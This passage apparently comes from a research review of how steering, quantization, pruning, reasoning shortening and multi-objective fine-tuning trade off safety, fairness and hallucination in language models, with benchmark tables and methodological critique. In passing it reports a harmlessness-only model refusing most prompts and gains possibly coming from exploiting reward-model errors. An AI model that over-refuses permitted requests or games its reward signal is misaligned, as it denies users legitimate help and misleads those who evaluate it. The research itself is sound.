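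Steering against hallucination moved political views in opposite directions in different models. These shifts are hard to interpret because Llama and Gemma often failed to choose either of the two political statements they were given. Across the standard steering runs, 67% of Llama's answers and 35% of Gemma's were invalid, compared with 0.1% of Qwen's. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the models gave to the two statements, but a shift in those probabilities may be a poor guide to what a user would read. Steering against bias was one of the interventions that led to invalid answers, which looks more like damage to the model's ability to follow instructions than a change of opinion.

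### How the results vary by method and model

Averages across methods hide large differences. The next table gives the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for three sizes of Qwen-2.5. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means the target behaviour itself got worse.

| Method | Hallucination: 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Bias: 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.25 | 3.17 | 1.20 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 2.15 |
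| CAA | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.23 | 1.46 | −0.05 |
| DIM | 1.20 | −1.89 | 0.49 | −2.75 | 0.54 | 6.88 |
| LAT | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 3.53 | 3.34 | 8.37 |
| PCA | 2.15 | 2.29 | 0.58 | 2.46 | 0.82 | 5.31 |

DIM had the worst ratio for bias in the smallest model and the second best in the largest. Its ratio averages about 1.6 across the three sizes, which looks like a modest benefit even though DIM increased bias in one of them. LAT had the best ratio for bias at every size, but a method that does very little can still have a high ratio. In Gemma and the largest Qwen model, LAT's ratio was above 7 even though it reduced bias only slightly.

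There were further reversals in the other models. In Gemma, ACE made hallucination worse, with a ratio of about −1, and CAA made bias worse. In Llama, PCA had the best ratio for hallucination, about 1.7, and also improved some social behaviours. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it.

These last two results are strong evidence that reducing one kind of hallucination does not have to increase the other. The model and the target were the same and only the method differed, yet PCA reduced both kinds.

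In some runs on Qwen, reducing implicit bias increased explicit bias. An engineer who measured only implicit bias could therefore report an improvement while explicit bias grew.

Steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its score for everyday morality by up to 21.2 points. With ACE and CAA, it also reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. Recognizing an immoral action in a test and avoiding a stereotype are evidently separate abilities in this model, or at least a single direction doesn't control both.

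### Evidence for blunt interventions

Making a blunt intervention more selective should reduce the damage it does. Siu and colleagues tested this by removing the check on ordinary instructions. Entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled, which means much of the potential damage came from directions a simple check could reject.

They also tried conditional steering, which changes the activations only when a prompt resembles those for the target behaviour. For hallucination, this was generally more effective than the standard version and increased entanglement only slightly. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the prompts that test for bias look much like ordinary ones, so the method intervenes on too many requests. In Qwen, conditional steering against bias sharply worsened the model's answers to questions about texts that contradict one another.

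Capacity explains these results less well. If side effects came from a shortage of parameters, the ratios should improve as the model grows. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the ratios for all five methods improved for bias but got worse for hallucination. This is a weak test, since the ratio also depends on how well each method works on its target, and even the largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters.

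Siu and colleagues mention superposition as a possible reason why behaviours interfere, which would make capacity part of the explanation. But they didn't measure how much the behaviours' directions overlap. They also steered only with fixed directions, so their results don't show how much of the damage a more flexible method would avoid. Finally, they limited answers to 64 tokens and didn't let the models reason before answering.

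### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could start by removing the overlap between two directions. Let d be the direction for fairness and u the direction for refusal, both of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding d to the activations also moves them by c along u. Adding d − cu instead moves them by

1 − c² along d, and 0 along u.

The corrected intervention keeps 96% of the movement along the fairness direction if c is 0.2, but only 19% if c is 0.9. If fairness still improved after the correction, without any loss of refusal, a researcher could conclude that the original intervention had affected refusal unnecessarily. If the fairness gain and the refusal loss both disappeared, the two properties would seem to rely on the same mechanism in this model. The researcher would still have to measure both behaviours, because the calculation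 holds only at the layer where the change is made, and later layers could mix the two directions again.

To test whether the damage comes from limited capacity or from a real conflict between the properties, the researcher could repeat the test in larger models trained on the same data, using two sets of prompts. A single answer would satisfy both properties in the first set, while the second would contain prompts where the properties require different answers, such as requests for staff records. If limited capacity causes the damage, the damage on the first set should shrink in the larger models. If conflicting requirements cause it, it should appear only on the second set and remain at every model size.

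The comparisons would need two controls. One is to adjust the interventions until they all improve fairness equally, because a weak method can otherwise look precise. The other is to steer the model by the same distance in a random direction. If that changed refusal just as much, the damage would come from disturbing the model at all, not from improving fairness.

An engineer could run a similar test on compressed models by protecting parameters for safety alone in one model and for fairness alone in another, at several budgets. If the two properties compete for capacity, each model should outperform the other on the property it was compressed to protect at the tightest budget, and the difference should shrink as the budget grows.

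## Does compression damage safety and fairness together?

If compression damaged safety and fairness together, an engineer who protected one would probably protect much of the other, and sums, floors and Pareto fronts would tend to select the same parameters. The choice among these methods matters more if the two kinds of damage vary independently. Most of the evidence comes from comparing already compressed models, which can show whether the damage occurs together but not whether protecting one property would have spared the other.

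### Six reliability properties

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares seven compression techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two prune half the parameters, three quantize to 4 or 8 bits, and two use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This gave 17 compressed models, some pruned in more than one pattern. Each score is a percentage of the original model's, so 100 means compression did not lower the score.

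Truthfulness, ethics and robustness to unusual inputs were strongly correlated with general performance (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). Safety was not (−0.04), and the correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant. A compressed model can therefore pass the usual tests of ability after losing much of its safety or fairness.

Von Rad and colleagues' published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.03 between safety and fairness across 17 compressed models, though the paper doesn't report how the two are related. The correlation is slightly negative for the Llama models alone (−0.08) and the Qwen models alone (−0.21). With only 17 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, and leaving out one distilled model raises the overall figure to 0.24. Safety fell in 14 models and fairness in 15, so both would be expected to fall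 in about 12 even if they were unrelated, and both did fall in 12.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama, GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen, AWQ, 4 bits | 99.0 | 93.1 | 102.6 |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.1 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone (distillation) | 91.9 | 71.9 | 124.1 |

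The choice between the AWQ and Low-Rank Clone versions of Qwen depends on the rule for weighing safety against fairness. AWQ averages 97.9 across the two properties and Low-Rank Clone averages 98.0, so an equally weighted sum slightly favours Low-Rank Clone, but a minimum score of 90 for each property rules it out.

Wanda is a pruning method that scores each parameter by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. In the 2:4 pattern, it zeroes two of every four neighbouring parameters, which lets graphics processors run the model faster. The 2:4 version of Llama kept only 31% of its reasoning score but seems to have kept nearly all of its safety and fairness. Its accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyped answers about social groups, fell from 79.2% to 37.3%. Von Rad and colleagues count BBQ as a test of multilingual and cultural performance, so this drop does not affect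 the fairness score.

The safety score averages how well a model resists attacks, refuses misuse and avoids needless refusals. A model that refused fewer requests of every kind could score lower on the first two measures and higher on the third.

### What an overall score conceals

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, asked whether someone who needs a small language model should train one from scratch or compress a larger one. They averaged scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness into an overall score. Safety is not among the four, so the results can't show whether it falls with fairness, but they do show how an average can mislead:

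| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 81.3 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 36.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 82.9 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 43.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ 4 bits | 81.3 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, Wanda unstructured | 80.9 | 56.9 | 64.4 | 29.8 | 58.0 |
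| Gemma-1.1-7B, Wanda 4:8 | 74.9 | 52.7 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 61.4 |

Pruning Llama-3.1-8B lowered its overall score by 4.2 points, but the average of the three properties other than fairness fell by 17.7. Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B left its overall score almost unchanged, although its robustness fell by 7.6 points and its fairness rose by 13.2.

Unstructured pruning can remove any parameter, while the 4:8 pattern must remove four in every eight. In the Gemma rows, the 4:8 version did worse than the unstructured one on ethics, privacy and robustness, but its fairness score gave it the higher overall score. This ranking resulted from equal weights and the range of the fairness scores, not from weights chosen to produce it.

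The main recommendation, to quantize a larger model, doesn't depend on the fairness scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits scored 63.9 overall with GPTQ, while four models with about 500 million parameters or fewer scored between 45.5 and 51.9. It also had the highest average on the three properties other than fairness, though SmolLM2-360M did better on privacy (48.6 against 40.4).

Lin and colleagues also prefer GPTQ to AWQ. The safety results of von Rad and colleagues suggest the opposite, because GPTQ preserved less safety than AWQ on both Llama and Qwen. Al Hakim and colleagues found the same on Llama. The choice of which properties to average can therefore matter as much as the weights they are given in the objective.

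### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. Developers can compress it by removing or merging experts. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, 2026), a poster at an ICML symposium, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B with different proportions of safety data. Merging experts caused the most instability. Quantization was generally steadier but still changed fairness and safety. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on fairness benchmarks even though their written answers had drifted further from those of the original model.

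Compression can also remove unwanted behaviour. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) reports that compression lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.421 to 0.365, and on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic statements about social groups, from 0.812 to 0.708. Further training after compression restored some useful abilities but could also restore hazardous knowledge and stereotyped associations. The study reports its measures separately and names no safest method, because the measures capture different things and a higher score is better on some but worse on others.

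### Stereotyped answers at low precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for the precision at which stereotypes appear. They used 12,148 BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. The table shows the share of questions that drew no stereotyped answer at full precision but at least one after quantization, along with the rise in perplexity:

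| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |

The questions in this table started with no stereotyped answers, so the rate could only rise. The very low rates at 8 bits suggest that random variation between runs explains little of the increase. But the table omits the questions on which a model's answers became less stereotyped.

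Across all questions, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. The remaining answers, which name the group the stereotype doesn't concern, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%, almost the same increase as for stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal argue that compressed models fall back on stereotypes learned in early training. The averages fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that the models guess because they lose the ability to withhold judgement.

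Open-ended answers show a different kind of failure. When Ferrara asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype, what replaced the challenges lost at 2.8 bits and below varied. The table compares each model with its full-precision original, except that the 1-bit model, which its developer trained to work at that precision, is compared with Qwen3.6-27B. All changes are in percentage points, and two judge models, Claude and Gemini, assessed whether an answer endorsed the stereotype:

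| Model and measured bits | Challenges (Claude) | Endorsements (Claude, Gemini) | Standard checks that worsened by at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1, −0.6 | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3, −7.5 | BBQ, by 20.0 |
| Bonsai-27B, 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4, +17.4 | BBQ, by 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9, +5.0 | two tests of refusal, by 5.7 and 3.1 |

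The two Qwen versions just repeated the opening in 26% and 53% of their answers. The 1-bit model, Bonsai, kept writing and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the original. It still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, so fairness got worse while this measure of safety held. Gemma got worse on both, although its BBQ accuracy rose from 98.7% to 100%.

The labels on quantized models can make findings appear to conflict. Ferrara measured the files and found that the "3-bit" versions of Qwen and Gemma store 4.31 and 4.01 bits per parameter, because some components keep higher precision. The stability of these versions therefore doesn't contradict the damage that Rath and Maliakkal found with a different 3-bit method.

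### Pruning

In a companion study, Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, put pruned models through the same BBQ test. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers after unstructured pruning with Wanda, with the rise in perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% (+47%) | 33.2% (+657%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% (+3.5%) | 40.5% (+63%) |
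| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% (+28%) | 38.1% (+337%) |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral gave stereotyped answers far more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, while its perplexity hardly changed. This is strong evidence that perplexity can fail to detect a serious loss of fairness. Rath and Maliakkal call this a paradox of smart pruning, because Wanda preserves the model's ability to predict text while making it more biased. In Gemma and Phi, however, perplexity rose while bias hardly changed.

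The results at 70% pruning look more like a general breakdown. Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, about what random choice among three options would give. On 47% to 59% of the questions where the original models never gave a stereotyped answer, the pruned models gave at least one across five attempts. A model that guessed at random on every attempt would give at least one on 87% of questions, and a model that guessed once per question and repeated its answer would do so on 33%. The observed range falls between these figures, so a new preference for stereotypes isn't needed to explain it.

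On the hardware that Rath and Maliakkal used, unstructured pruning made the model less fair without saving storage or time.

Safety can also fall abruptly. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp loss of safety between 30% and 50% pruning with Wanda in a model that processes images and text, while a 4-bit method preserved refusals better. At 50% pruning, disabling 30 components that had seemed critical for safety left the refusal rate at 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after disabling random ones. Protecting a few components might therefore do little for safety in a model pruned this heavily.

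### Answers that flip in both directions

An average can stay the same even when many individual answers change. If a model gives 300 biased answers out of 1,000, and then 100 of those become unbiased while 100 previously unbiased answers become biased, the total is still 300, but one answer in five has changed.

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and 21% flipped on a test that uses longer conversations. The 21% figure is less certain because it depends on a judge model, Llama Guard 3. On some of the open-ended tests, only 40–55% of the bias changes that Llama Guard 3 flagged were real.

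Most changed answers seem to come from near-ties between the options. When a model was very uncertain, its answer changed in 10–20% of cases, compared with under 2% on most tests when it was confident. A small rounding error can change a close decision in either direction, and stronger quantization changes more of them. Average bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of comparisons at 8 bits and in 9–13% at 4 bits. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

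The flips affected some groups differently from others. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. An average over groups can stay stable because an improvement for one offsets a deterioration for another, so relying on it is hard to reconcile with a definition of fairness as equal treatment.

Hua and colleagues found no overall tendency towards more or less bias, whereas Rath and Maliakkal found a net increase in stereotyped answers. Precision may explain the difference, since Hua and colleagues did not test below 4 bits and most of the increase that Rath and Maliakkal found came at 3 bits.

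### Shortening a model's reasoning

Some developers save resources by shortening the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, measured how this affects safety, resistance to hallucination and performance in different languages. They didn't measure fairness, but their results test whether properties deteriorate together. For Qwen3-8B they report:

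| Version | Safe answers, HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed, AgentHarm | Truthful answers, FaithEval | Multilingual accuracy | Mean tokens, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
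| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |

L1-Exact, which uses reinforcement learning to control output length, made the model less safe on both tests but better at the other two tasks. TokenSkip mainly harmed multilingual accuracy. Which property suffered also depended on the model. In the much smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1-Exact barely changed safety (21.5% to 20.3%) but reduced truthful answers from 51.0% to 34.6%.

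Zeng and colleagues trained the DPO version on pairs in which the preferred answer was both shorter and better. It stayed close to the original model on every property and shortened the reasoning on two sets of math problems by 19.3%. On HarmBench it cut only 5% of the tokens, compared with 19% for L1-Exact, so part of its safety advantage over L1-Exact may come from changing less. But TokenSkip cut 27% and was about as safe, which suggests that how a method shortens the reasoning matters more than how much. On two other models, the DPO version gave more safe answers than the original. Zeng and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the training pairs from that of DPO itself.

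They also combine each property with the savings in length:

E = (score / original score)² × √(original length / new length).

A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. L1-Exact gets 0.81 for safety, 1.29 for truthful answers and 1.39 for multilingual accuracy. The average is 1.16, which would make the model look improved even though its safety fell by 10 points. Zeng and colleagues therefore report the three values separately. The formula also rewards shorter reasoning, so TokenSkip gets 1.05 for safety despite a fall of 3.5 points.

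### When the test changes with the model

A test with a constant error can still detect a real change, although it may understate its size. The danger is an error that differs between the original and the compressed model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express this with a formula. If a model truly refuses a share π of requests, and a detector recognizes a share s of refusals and a share c of other answers, the measured refusal rate is

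sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never counts other answers as refusals. If quantization changes the model's wording so that the detector recognizes 80% of refusals instead of 90%, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48%. The model would seem less safe even though it refuses just as often.

Abbas and colleagues looked for such errors in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. A common type of detector, which searches the start of an answer for set phrases, found only a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included known failures. One cause was a curved apostrophe that the phrase list didn't contain. With a corrected detector, they found that refusals fell by 4.7 percentage points when the models were compressed to 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the fall was 3.6 points,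 and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points.

Quantization probably reduced safety, but by less than the detector's results indicated. The calibrated estimate assumes that people would label answers of a given type the same way at both precisions. The sample of 100 labelled answers was too small to test this assumption well, and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on final labels.

In the same experiments, no model clearly became both less safe and less fair at 4 bits. Four of the eight models refused significantly fewer harmful requests, but their accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions hardly changed in three cases and rose by 2.6 points in the fourth. Only one model's BBQ accuracy fell significantly, by 0.8 points, and its refusals did not change significantly.

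But some of these models already scored low on this fairness test before compression, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" for 0.6% of the ambiguous questions when the researchers scored each option's text separately, and for 47.8% when they listed the options under letters.

Formats can even reverse an effect. On HaluEval, where a model chooses between a correct and an invented answer, the measured effect of 4-bit quantization on SmolLM2-1.7B was:

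- **+9.8 points** when scoring used the average log-probability of each option's tokens.
- **+0.8 points** when it used their total.
- **−13.6 points** with lettered options in their original order.
- **−7.3 points** with lettered options, averaged over two orders.

Quantization changed how strongly all eight models favoured the first option. Rath and Maliakkal asked models to answer BBQ with a single letter, so such a shift could explain some of the newly stereotyped answers.

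Counts of flipped answers also need a control for how questions are grouped when the computer processes them together. With LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, regrouping the questions changed 0.8–6.4% of answers. That was 57–119% as many as quantization changed, depending on the model. The effect disappeared when activations stayed at 16 bits, as they do in the 8-bit models that Hua and colleagues tested.

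Judge models can add errors of their own. In Ferrara's test, Claude initially counted 68 of the 2.27-bit Qwen model's 800 answers as endorsements of a stereotype when they merely repeated the prompt. This would have added 8.5 percentage points to the endorsement rate if Ferrara had not introduced a rule for such answers.

### Method, model or test?

Abbas and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of eight aspects of trustworthiness in large models. It found moderate quantization largely benign, which was the prevailing view at the time. Much of the later evidence, including results from Ferrara and from Hua and colleagues, supports this for average bias scores at 4 bits or more. Most of the studies also find that damage grows at lower precision and that pruning is riskier than moderate quantization. Safety at 4 bits is less predictable than average bias. For example, the Q-resafe repair experiments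 began with 4-bit models that had become much less safe.

The compression method and the model each explain some of the differences. In two studies of the same Llama model, GPTQ harmed safety more than AWQ did. The same pruning made Mistral much more biased but left Gemma's bias unchanged. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* also reports that the effects depend strongly on the model. In *Fairness is Not Silence* (2025), 4-bit AWQ improved Llama-3.2-3B's answers to ambiguous questions but increased Phi-4-Mini's disability bias by more than 7 points. According to the same study, some models look fair only because they guess or avoid the question.

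Perhaps the largest conflict between studies comes from their use of different tests. Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept 67.5% of its fairness score after 4-bit AWQ. Al Hakim and colleagues used the same method on the same model and found changes of less than one point on StereoSet and Jigsaw.

Even using the same family of tests doesn't guarantee agreement. Von Rad and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both took their fairness tests from TrustLLM, a collection of benchmarks. The table shows the fairness that remained, as a percentage of the original model's:

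| Model and method | Von Rad and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ, 4 bits | 103 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ, 4 bits | 72 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda, 2:4 | 75 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 58 | 108 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda, 2:4 | 94 | 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 90 | 124 |

Part of the gap may come from how the scores were averaged. Lin and colleagues average the raw scores of several fairness tests, while von Rad and colleagues first divide each score by the original model's and then average the ratios. Suppose a model scores 80 and 10 on two tests before compression, and 80 and 2 afterwards. The average raw score falls from 45 to 41, so the model keeps 91% of its fairness by the first method. It keeps only 60% by the second, the average of 100% and 20%. The two groups also chose somewhat different tests from the collection and appear to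 have used different texts to guide the pruning, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gap each difference explains.

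## Does the method of aggregation change the result of fine-tuning?

Averaging benchmark scores differently can change how fair a compressed model looks, while combining the objectives differently in fine-tuning can change the model itself. Researchers have directly compared methods of combining objectives, and their longest-running dispute is over whether any method works better than a plain weighted sum.

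### Do specialized methods beat a weighted sum?

Researchers in multi-task learning have often blamed poor results on simply summing the tasks' losses, and have proposed specialized methods, such as MGDA, that combine the tasks' gradients in other ways. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with the unweighted sum on image recognition and reinforcement learning. None was consistently better than the sum. On a two-task test with handwritten digits, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped across ten runs.

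Kurin and colleagues used the usual protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, when training on the sum. They also chose each model on validation data and tested it on separate data, whereas several earlier studies had reported validation results. They argue that the specialized methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. Training on the sum also takes less computation, because it needs only one gradient calculation per step.

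Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year using a different approach. According to Kurin and colleagues, Xin's group argued that tuning the objective weights is enough to match the specialized methods.

Later work has mostly supported the weighted sum. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large-scale studies in which weighted sums did at least as well as the alternatives. It identifies the main open problem as finding good weights without much compute, since each set normally needs its own training run, and proposes a way to find them within a single run.

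Theory gives little reason to prefer one method. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) covers the weighted sum, MGDA and Nash bargaining with one convergence theory. All three approach points where no small change would improve every objective at once. If the losses are convex and every step lowers all of them, training also approaches the minimum of some weighted sum, so the methods differ only in the weights they arrive at. However, language model losses are not convex, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raises problems that the early experiments did not cover.

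### Normalizing rewards before or after adding them

A common algorithm for fine-tuning language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Developers with several rewards usually add them first and then normalize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide important differences. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each response can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages (the normalized totals) are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both rewards instead, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap.

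GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before summing them. The advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but become −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Separate normalization also stops the reward with the largest variance from dominating. Suppose safety rewards range from 0 to 10, fairness rewards are 0 or 1, and the model writes four responses:

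| Response | Safety | Fairness | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Q | 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
| R | 2 | 1 | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| S | 0 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.92 |

Adding first favours P, the safest response, although it scores zero for fairness. Normalizing first favours Q, which is nearly as safe and also fair, but it ranks R slightly above P, although R is 8 points less safe. As with any choice of scale, whether this is an improvement depends on how much fairness should count.

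With GDPO, that scale also changes from prompt to prompt. A response that earns a binary reward gets a normalized score of 0.97 for it if half of the 16 responses earn it, and 3.75 if no other response does.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. It proves that when training adds the rewards first, a response's advantage depends only on the total, not on how much each reward contributed. This is a defect only if the total fails to capture what the developer wants. A developer who values a point of each reward equally should treat two responses with the same total alike.

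GDPO doesn't always tell such responses apart either. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the two sets of normalized scores are opposites, so they cancel out. When two binary rewards conflict completely, the model learns nothing from the group under either method.

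In experiments, GDPO usually did better:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
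| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-use results are averages over five runs. GRPO was slightly better in a few other comparisons, such as Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems (85.2% against 84.3%). None of the experiments used a safety or fairness reward.

Changing the objective weights often had little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or half for DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The model quickly learned brevity, the easier objective, regardless of its weight.

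Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself, so that brevity counted only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. This rule resembles a floor, and a developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when a response is safe.

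### Three methods for conflicting objectives

Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), by Li and colleagues, divides each objective's gradient by its length raised to a power p before applying MGDA. Each objective then improves at a rate proportional to its original gradient's length raised to the same power. This favors objectives with larger gradients, which may have more room to improve. If p is 2 and the gradients are perpendicular, GAPO moves the parameters in the same direction as the sum of the original gradients.

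Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
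| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, and did better on both than MGDA or Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting Safe RLHF's safety limit, so its Lagrange multiplier soon fell and training gave harmlessness little weight. If so, the limit worked as intended, but that doesn't explain why Safe RLHF also produced a less helpful model than GAPO.

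The same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so some of the gains could come from exploiting the reward models' errors. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also rated GAPO with p = 1 above Safe RLHF.

The table doesn't include a plain weighted sum. In a separate comparison, a version of GAPO that accepts user weights generally did better than the sum with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the sum did slightly better with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A developer who puts safety far ahead of helpfulness might therefore gain nothing from the more complicated method.

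*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a method, PAMA, that aims to reduce the computation needed for this kind of balancing. PAMA finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero, which involves only one number per objective, whereas MGDA averages gradients that each have billions of entries. If the advantages have different signs, the result is zero, and otherwise it is the advantage nearest to zero. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, this step takes about 10 operations instead of 10¹², although training still has to compute a gradient to update the model.

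PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero. If a response has an advantage of 3 for safety and 1 for fairness, the combined advantage is 1. If the two are 3 and −1, the −1 becomes zero, so the combined advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that response. He and Maghsudi justify the method by proving that the quantity it minimizes is an upper bound on the quantity MGDA minimizes. They treat a value of zero as a sign that no direction improves every objective, but the value can also be zero because no response did well on all the objectives at once.

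In one experiment, LLaMA-2 7B was trained to give responses that were both harmless and long. Harmlessness rose steadily with PAMA, levelled off at a lower value with a fixed weighted sum, and fluctuated with an approximate form of MGDA. This is a fairly mild test of conflict between objectives, because a long response need not be harmful.

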